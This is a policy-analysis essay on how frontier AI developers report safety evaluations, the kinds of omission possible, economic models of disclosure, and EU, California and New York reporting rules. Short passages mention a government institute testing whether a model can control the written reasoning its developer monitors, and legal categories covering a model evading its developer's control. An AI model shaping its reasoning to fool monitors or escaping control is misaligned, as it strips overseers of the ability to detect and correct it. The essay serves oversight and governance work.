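# Standardised reporting of frontier AI safety evaluations, and whether it exposes omissions to regulators

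## What developers report about safety, to whom, and what can be left out

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they usually run safety evaluations to test whether it can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, and most publish a report on the results. At first each company decided what to include. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since imposed reporting duties, and researchers have proposed common formats in which every developer would fill in the same fields. Supporters hope a common format would let regulators and auditors quickly see where a developer has disclosed too little. Judging whether it would requires knowing how test results get into a report and how they can be left out.

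### From a test score to a release decision

A test for dangerous capabilities starts from a particular harm and a particular person who might attempt it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames the question as how much closer the model brings that person to the harm than their existing tools do.

One of OpenAI's concerns is that a novice with basic technical training could make a known biological weapon. Its staff suspect that a main obstacle for such a person is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so they built a test of that skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions on each, for 156 in all. Each question describes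 a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. Twelve independent experts with PhDs provided a human baseline, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 48.44%.

Astra also refused some of the questions, because OpenAI trains its models to decline requests that could help someone do harm. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, so OpenAI computed a second score that counts every refusal as correct. It treats that score, 63.46%, as an upper bound.

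A single test score does little to establish how dangerous a model is. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold", a score taken as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. It counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI called this a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change the classification.

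On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% before adjusting for refusals and 90% after. A reader who saw only the unadjusted scores would have counted two tests above the threshold instead of three. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI cautions that its results are a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs could bring out more ability.

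Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile the test scores, with anything that affects how to interpret them, into an internal Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff compile a second internal report on the safeguards, the panel makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, so the public may see less than the panel does.

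A safety test result can change how a developer releases a model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, after internal tests of Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. It said in a later post that only a group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. The system card followed on 3 September and reported that Astra had reached the Critical level.

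Developers also file reports with regulators. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI submit a Safety and Security Model Report (EU Model Report) to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them. The California and New York statutes require developers to publish a transparency report on a new model. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach. The same test can therefore appear in an internal report, a public report and a regulatory filing, with a different amount of detail in each.

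### The documents and their readers

When developers publish a document on a new model's testing, they call it a system card, a model card or a safety report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the convenient term "model report" for all of these.

A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks a developer tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The EU, California and New York rules all build on the idea.

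A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Setting out each step lets critics look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. A risk report covers similar material but need not conclude that the system is safe. In it, the developer gives its overall assessment of a risk, with the evidence for and against. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its model releases. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, and the company must explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks.

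Anyone can read a model report, but those who act on it are mostly journalists and outside researchers. Reed and colleagues think this wider readership matters because the science of evaluation is young and developers sometimes test under heavy time pressure. Regulators read what the law entitles them to, which can include details the public never sees.

Auditors and other outside reviewers can see more of the evidence. Anthropic plans to give reviewers an almost unredacted risk report and have them publish a commentary on it, including on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. So far it has committed to this only when either a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to assess the conclusions, or the company's oversight trust asks for a review.

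Government institutes run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how far Astra could control its written reasoning, which matters because OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card includes the institute's caveats that the testers had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model carries out tasks as an agent.

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold details of their safety tests. Details of a weapons-related test can be dangerous, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Developers can still disclose that they have left something out. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. An attestation goes further, with an independent party stating that it has seen the withheld details and what it concluded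 from them.

### Six kinds of omission

An omission is information that a reader needs to judge a safety claim but that the report does not contain, whether or not the developer left it out on purpose.

1. There is no document at all. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.
2. The document lacks an item, or has too little detail on it. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind left out how human experts score on the same chemistry and biology tests, Reed and colleagues found.
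3. The developer has a result and does not report it. xAI claimed to have evaluated Grok 4 internally, Nolan wrote, and gave no details.
4. Nobody ran the test. OpenAI did not rerun its GPT-5 safety tests, biology apart, on the "pro" setting that spends extra computation on each answer, according to passages that commenters quoted under Mahajan and a co-author's *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026).
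5. The evidence stops short of the conclusion. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people using the internet alone. A 153-person laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the work. A developer who argued from written protocols straight to finished weapons would have skipped a step.
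6. A statement has gone out of date. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model at the Critical level, and by September 2026 it had one.

A release can fall into several of these categories, as Grok 4 does, and missing documentation can be published later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The report that Reed and colleagues later examined dates from 27 June.

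Outsiders cannot tell an unreported result from a test that was never run. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it published a system card for Thinking and no safety results for Pro. Mahajan and a co-author could find no public information on whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately. After commenters pointed it out, they added a possible innocent explanation. Pro is probably the same underlying model with extra machinery around it, and OpenAI had argued in the case of GPT-5 that results for the plain version were strong proxies. Yet OpenAI had run its biological tests on GPT-5's pro setting, because the model was close to the High threshold. Readers could not tell whether it did so again for GPT-5.4. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had already complained about an earlier model, o3-pro, saying that if the company skipped a full assessment,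 it should say so.

Out-of-date statements are easier to handle when the developer logs its changes. OpenAI keeps a dated list of revisions at the top of the Astra system card. On 22 September, it noted there that it had corrected some health-test scores after a misconfiguration. Silent revisions are harder to catch. In these, the developer makes a material change to a published commitment but does not identify it in its own account of the revision. Sometimes it is public knowledge that a document is becoming out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

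A common layout makes missing items easy to spot. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out developers' tests in one table, where some cells contain only the words "Not Mentioned". But those cells show only that the institute found no information on that item. The developer may have an unpublished result, or may never have tested for it.

### From an empty field to a decision

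A common format can usefully expose an omission only if the form has a field for the item, the developer leaves the item out, a reader notices, and someone with power acts.

Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out expert scores. They compared the report with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, which includes an item for human baselines but was published after the report was written. When they added the human scores themselves, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons favours the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited them to object, but they had no authority to make a company report missing information.

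A developer can also omit information without leaving a field blank. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests, which have a fixed set of questions or tasks, so a developer could fill in every field and still leave out a study of human users. A developer can also fill a field with something vague, and someone must then judge whether the entry is good enough. For most of the tests they examined, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. In a few cases they had to take a majority vote.

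Whether anyone notices missing safety results can depend on luck. Mahajan and the co-author discovered the gap for OpenAI's Pro models after meaning to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally running it on GPT-5.2 Pro, which used $6,000 of computing. The score was surprisingly high, so they looked for OpenAI's safety results to check it against and found that OpenAI had published none for that model. Other people had complained about missing results for earlier Pro models, and the gap had come back.

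Regulators have powers that those readers lacked. The EU AI Office, for example, can issue a request for information, a formal demand that a provider supply documents or answers. A common reporting format would make it easier for the office's staff to spot missing information, because they could check for blank fields. It would not give them new powers or require them to use their existing ones. It also would not reveal the omission of a test that its drafters had not thought to include, because there would be no field for that test.

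## When a missing answer tells a regulator something: the economics of disclosure

If a company could easily have published a good safety result and didn't, a sensible reader will suspect that the result was bad. Economists call the full version of this argument unravelling, because each company that discloses makes silence look worse for the rest, until nearly all of them disclose. They developed it for sellers who know more about a product than buyers do, and for managers who know more about a firm than investors do. Applying it to AI safety reports is an inference, only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

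### How silence becomes bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that sellers may reveal what they know even if they have no legal duty to.

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where 0 is the most dangerous result and 1 the safest. A regulator knows the five scores but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, and each wants the regulator to think its model is safe.

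1. If all five stay silent, the regulator's best guess for each is the average, 0.5. The developers with 0.7 and 0.9 do better by publishing.
2. Once they publish, a silent developer must have 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so the regulator's guess falls to 0.3. The developer with 0.5 now does better by publishing.
3. That leaves 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2, so the developer with 0.3 publishes too.
4. Only the developer with 0.1 is still silent, and the regulator knows its score anyway.

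The developers don't have to go through these rounds in real time, because they and the regulator can all foresee where the reasoning ends. The developer that scored 0.3 publishes its poor score only so that the regulator won't mistake it for the one that scored 0.1.

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

- The regulator knows that every developer has a result.
- Publishing costs nothing.
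- Developers can stay silent but can't publish a false result.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and every developer wants to look as safe as possible.
- The regulator is as suspicious of silence as the steps above require, and developers expect it to be.

### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). He considered a manager whose news about the firm would also be useful to competitors. Investors who hear nothing then can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the cost of publishing it.

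The effect is easy to calculate if every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let c be the cost of publishing, measured in the same units as the regulator's opinion of the developer, and suppose developers scoring below some threshold t stay silent. The regulator's best guess of a silent developer's score is then t/2. A developer scoring exactly t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of scores stay hidden, even though the regulator knows that every developer has a score.

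Disclosure has drawbacks for AI developers, such as the risk of giving away dangerous details. Most of these drawbacks come from making the details public, and a developer can avoid many of them by filing the details confidentially or having an independent party attest to them. A regulator with confidential access therefore has more reason than the public to treat a missing answer as bad news.

### When the reader can't tell whether a result exists

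In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye assumed that disclosure was free but that investors were unsure whether the manager had any information. In the case of safety tests, a developer has a result with probability p, and a developer without one can't prove that it has none. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look the same as one with no result.

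As before, suppose that every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that developers scoring below t stay silent. The regulator can meet two kinds of silent developer:

- A developer with no result. The chance of this is 1 − p, and the regulator's best guess for such a model is the overall average, 1/2.
- A developer hiding a result below t. The chance of this is p × t, and the average hidden score is t/2.

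The regulator's guess for a silent developer is the average of 1/2 and t/2, weighted by those chances:

guess = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer publishes when its score is higher than this guess and stays silent when it is lower, so the guess must equal t. Setting it equal to t and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

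t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The chance that a developer is silent, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Scores below this stay hidden (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.05 can stay silent and the regulator will treat its model as if it had scored 0.41. The regulator correctly infers that 29% of silent developers are hiding a score, but it can't tell which ones. It therefore also marks down developers that never ran the test, from 0.5 to 0.41.

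The threshold falls slowly as testing becomes more common. At p = 0.9, one developer in ten has an innocent reason for silence, and nearly a quarter of the possible scores are still bad enough to hide. The threshold doesn't fall to 0.03 until p = 0.999. More testing can increase hiding at first. About 21% of all developers hide a result at p = 0.5, and 25% do at p = 0.75, where hiding peaks. These values of p are illustrations, since outsiders can't easily know the true share for any given safety test.

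### Asking whether the test was run

Suppose the reporting form has a separate field where the developer must state truthfully whether it ran the test on this version of the model. A developer that answers "no" has an innocent explanation for the missing result, so the regulator's guess for it goes back up to 0.5. That explanation is no longer available to a developer that answers "yes" and leaves the result blank. Among developers that answer "yes", p is now 1, so the original argument applies. The threshold falls to zero, and a developer with 0.05 can no longer get the regulator to guess 0.41 by leaving the result blank.

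The field would do this even if the regulator saw no extra scores. It would also help where the law already requires developers to hand over all their results, because a developer can still leave a blank and let readers assume there was nothing to report.

Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were both released without published safety results, but only xAI claimed to have tested its model internally. If that claim was true, readers could rule out the possibility that no results existed, and the main excuse left was the cost of publishing them. For GPT-5.4 Pro, a truthful yes or no from OpenAI on whether it had tested the model would have told readers a good deal, even without scores.

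However, the field changes the incentive to run the test. In Dye's setting a developer can't lose by testing, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. With p at 0.5, the regulator rates a model at about 0.59 on average if its developer has a result, and at 0.41 if it doesn't. Once the field exists, tested and untested models both get 0.5 on average. A developer that has to pay for the test, or expects to do badly on it, is then better off not running it and answering "no".

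A regulator that noticed this would stop rating untested models at 0.5. It could treat "no" as a bad sign as well, but that would punish developers with good reasons for skipping a test, such as having already tested a nearly identical model. Requiring the test is the more direct remedy.

### How well the assumptions fit AI reports

The examples above assume that a developer can't falsely answer "no". In practice one might, depending on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. If all the others answer truthfully, a developer whose score is 0 can gain 0.5 by falsely claiming that it never ran the test. A regulator that catches one false answer in ten would need a penalty worth at least ten times that gain to deter it. If the penalty is smaller, some developers with the worst results will answer "no", and the regulator will again face Dye's problem of being unable to tell them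 from developers that have no result to report. Staff who know which tests their company ran could make false answers riskier, because they can contradict a yes-or-no statement about a past event much more easily than a claim that a model is "low risk".

The assumption of an agreed scale of safety fits safety tests less well. Fat content is a single number, but a safety test can produce several numbers that support different conclusions. Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test fell below or above the threshold depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI published both figures, but a developer that published only the lower one would have left no blank to make a regulator suspicious.

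Elicitation makes this worse, because a developer can get a more reassuring result by making less effort to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose a developer tries three versions of a test and reports only the safest-looking score. If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest, the reported score will average 0.75. A regulator that knows there were three versions can allow for this. If it thinks there was only one, it will mistake a mediocre model for a fairly safe one. The developer could truthfully answer "yes" to "did you run this test?", so the form would also have to ask how many versions it ran and which one it is reporting. Clinical trial registration addresses a similar problem by having researchers record their plans before the results come in.

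Developers don't always want to look as safe as possible. A high score on a cybersecurity test may worry a safety regulator but appeal to a customer who wants to find flaws in their own software. A company may therefore choose to publish a result that it would have hidden if it only wanted to look safe. This can help the regulator, but it also means that a missing score isn't always an alarming one. The company may have left out a low score to avoid looking behind its competitors.

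### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of blanks. If readers assume a score of 0.5 for every blank, developers scoring below 0.5 have a reason to stay silent. Half of all results would then stay hidden, even if publishing were free and everyone knew that every developer had run the test.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied disclosure in a laboratory game. One participant, the sender, learned a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to a second participant, the receiver, or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

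This game is designed so that most of the assumptions that are doubtful for AI reports hold. Receivers know that the sender has a number, the sender pays nothing to show it, and everyone agrees that 5 is the best number to have. If receivers were fully suspicious, they would guess 1 whenever the sender showed no number, so a sender with a 2 would have a reason to show it.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders showed their good numbers and withheld their bad ones. Participants were also asked what they expected the other side to do. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would react. Receivers acted on their beliefs too, but many of them assumed that withheld numbers were better than they were. Senders hid bad numbers because they expected receivers to react this way, and on average they were right.

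Many receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", a condition that could also apply to regulators. An official who sees a blank in a safety report learns what was left out only if the developer later supplies the result, or if it comes out through an audit, a leak or an accident. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an official could read reports for years without getting much feedback. But officials read reports for a living and, unlike the receivers in the game, can ask questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the public reads a system card than about how the EU AI Office reads a filing.

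Readers also have to notice that an answer is missing. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed research on laws that require companies to disclose information. They concluded that psychological factors, such as recipients' limited attention and biased estimates of probability, complicate the economic predictions and sometimes radically change them. A common format can help with attention, since an empty box is easier to see than a missing paragraph in a 200-page document, but it does less for a reader who sees the empty box and assumes that all is well.

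A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. A safety form could do this for regulators by replacing the blank with a choice between "not run", "run and withheld" and "run and reported". An official who reads "run and withheld" could then ask for the results without having to infer that they exist.

### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

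The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made previously voluntary nutrition labels compulsory on most foods in the United States. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used scanner data and label information to compare supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change.

Before the law made nutrition labels compulsory, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most higher-fat dressings did not. Unravelling would produce this pattern in its first steps, but it had stopped partway, since the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Once all dressings had to carry labels, the fattest ones lost a significant share of their sales. Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*, which draws on an article in Cornell University's newspaper, puts the fall in sales of high-fat dressings at roughly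 5%.

If unravelling had been complete, shoppers would already have known which dressings were fattest, and the new labels would have changed nothing. The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers were naive, because even suspicious shoppers could only have guessed the average fat content of the unlabelled dressings, and would have turned away from the fattest ones once labels identified them. It is harder to explain why the makers of the leaner unlabelled dressings hadn't labelled them voluntarily, since they could have done so cheaply and credibly. One likely reason is that too few shoppers were drawing conclusions from a missing label to make labelling worthwhile.

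This is an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure for AI reports, even when the information is simple and the company certainly has it. Safety results are harder to interpret than fat content, and companies have better excuses for not having them.

The same law also produced a less encouraging result. Two years earlier, Mathios had studied cooking oils in *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*. Nearly all of these oils carried a nutrition label before the law took effect, but afterwards their producers could no longer make health claims. The rules barred such claims for any food above a certain fat content, and every cooking oil exceeded it, with about 14 grams of fat per serving. Canola oil producers had been advertising their product as low in saturated fat and therefore better for the heart.

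Mathios used sales data from twenty stores of an upscale New York supermarket chain, covering two separate weeks before the rules on health claims took effect in May 1993 and five after. Once the claims stopped, shoppers moved towards oils with more saturated fat. He compared the same stores over time, so something else that changed in those two years might explain part of the shift, and he did not check whether people used less oil overall. Still, nearly all the bottles had carried nutrition labels throughout, and shoppers apparently made less use of the information once nobody was telling them why it mattered. Officials would face a similar difficulty with a safety form that gave a score but did not indicate what score would be dangerous.

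## What the EU, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

An omission stands out only if the developer was required to report the missing information. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed rules that require frontier developers to report information, but the rules vary widely in detail. The EU requires the most, and most of it goes only to its regulator. California and New York require less and want it published, but they also collect regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

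### The EU's Model Report

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation on it, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the EU-wide risks it could pose, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York statutes.

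Neither article describes a safety report. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list what an EU Model Report must contain. They note that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, though a company can sign it as a way of showing that it complies.

A signatory must justify in detail why it finds the model's risks acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and say whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

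The evidence behind that decision must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For these evaluations, the signatory must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines where they exist. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would not meet these requirements because it left out expert scores. The signatory must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the model behaved as the signatory reported.

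Test scores alone don't show how likely a harm is, so the signatory must also estimate each systemic risk and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have elicited the model's full capabilities, and describe the safeguards' limits. If it sells several versions of a model, it must explain how they differ in risk, a requirement relevant to cases like GPT-5.4 Pro.

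The Code effectively requires each signatory to tell the AI Office whether it used independent evaluators. If it did, it must explain why it chose them and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If it did not, it must justify that decision.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, and the AI Office receives it unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one straight away. The interim report has to contain the justification for release and any developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read. It doesn't have to contain the test results, so officials may have the company's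 conclusion without the evidence for it for about three weeks after a release.

Signatories also keep more detailed records, including a fuller description of their evaluations, for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can request them.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and Samwald and colleagues don't require them to mark what they removed. A reader who finds no human baseline in the summary can't tell whether the company never had one, removed it or thought it too detailed to mention.

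### California's transparency report

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

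Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns a safety test, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release one of the most capable models in the world and comply without reporting any safety results.

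A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third parties were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card, so companies that already publish system cards don't need a new document.

Two definitions narrow what these summaries have to cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

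- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading its developer's or user's control.

A test of whether a model can manipulate voters would normally fall outside this list, but the EU's signatories have to consider risks to democratic processes when deciding which risks to assess.

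The safety framework also narrows the reporting duty, because a large developer must summarise only the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If its staff ran a test that the framework doesn't call for and got a worrying result, the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report that result. The EU's wording, which covers all relevant results, leaves less room for that argument.

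The developer also writes the framework, which must cover ten listed topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Whether a model like GPT-5.4 Pro gets a separate report could therefore depend on the developer's own rule.

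Some developers keep this document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their legal frameworks, so a reader who wants to know whether a promise is binding has to check which document contains it.

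SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Economic models of disclosure assume that a company can stay silent but can't lie, and this ban gives that assumption some legal force.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They are not routinely required to send that text to the state.

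The rule is stricter than the EU's rule for public summaries, but it is easy to avoid. A developer only has to explain what it cuts from a document, and the transparency report is made up of summaries. A developer that summarises a weapons test in two vague sentences has not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the missing detail.

### New York's version, and Illinois'

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Lawmakers had rewritten the act to follow California's law closely. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

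The final text of New York's law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's, and the same rules on redaction and on what the transparency report must contain. The ten framework topics also match, but New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. An official who received a vague framework would therefore have a slightly better argument in New York that it was inadequate.

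The larger difference is that New York has created an office to run the law. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened a portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register there by 1 January. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers, a financial news site.

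A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact for official questions. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model gets a new owner. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The statement contains no test results, so officials can use it to find out whom to ask about a missing result, but not to detect that one is missing.

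Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the requirements as similar to California's, plus independent compliance audits.

| | EU (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with a model "with systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; safety results only from those with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
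| Safety content | Reasons for release, all relevant test results and methods, samples, external reports | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and third parties' involvement | Same as California |
| When | By market release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By deployment | By deployment |
| Who reads it | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
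| What developers may withhold | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that would harm security or public safety or break another law; they must explain redactions | Same as California |
| Models in internal use | No separate report; the Model Report covers earlier use once the model is on the market | Confidential summaries, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Confidential summaries, every three months or on a schedule that DIGIT accepts |

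### How standardised the reports are

The California and New York laws name topics for developers to report on but set no standard way to report a safety test, so developers choose the layout, the level of detail and the units. Yet California's legislature declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, and New York's used almost the same words. California's law, SB 53, encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but explicitly doesn't require them.

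The two states wrote something like a form for critical safety incidents, such as a model causing a death after its developer loses control of it. The reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so an official can see at once if any of the four is missing. Neither statute itemises safety tests in the same way, for instance by requiring the number of questions, the number of attempts and the share of refusals.

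The EU comes closer, because its list names elicitation, scoring and human baselines as separate items, which an official could quickly turn into a checklist. But most of the items call for "a description", which could be one sentence or ten pages, and the list contains few numbers, one of which is the minimum of five samples. For serious incidents, the Code has signatories record which of the required facts they don't yet have, but it has no such general rule for test results.

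The EU does have standard forms for other kinds of reporting. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training data on a template from the AI Office, and another chapter of the Code includes a documentation form with fields for details such as the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. The instructions for reporting energy use are therefore more precise than those for reporting whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

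Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that transparency rules should be lightweight and flexible enough to adapt as best practice changes, and shouldn't lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense. This is a good argument against telling developers which tests to run, since a test can become too easy within months, but a weaker one against fixed reporting fields. Regulators can ask developers to report how many attempts the model had at each task without telling them how many to allow.

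New York could still write such a form. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office can also decide the form and content of the disclosure statement. California's law gives no agency a similar power over the transparency report.

### One test, two compliant reports

The reporting requirements leave developers a lot of freedom. For example, Astra's score on OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge test was below the 80% threshold before adjusting for refusals (63.33%) and above it afterwards (90%).

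Two developers with these results could report them differently. One might publish both scores, the threshold, the number of questions and an explanation of the refusals, and conclude that the model may be dangerous. The other might write only that its model scored 63% on an internal biology test, below the company's threshold of 80%. Both would have summarised an assessment and given its result, as California and New York require, but their readers would get opposite impressions from the same results.

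An official might call the second report misleading, because the developer knew that refusals had lowered the score. The developer could reply that it reported the true score in good faith, and that the law doesn't mention refusals. It's hard to predict who would win. But the official would first have to suspect refusals, and the report would contain no sign of them.

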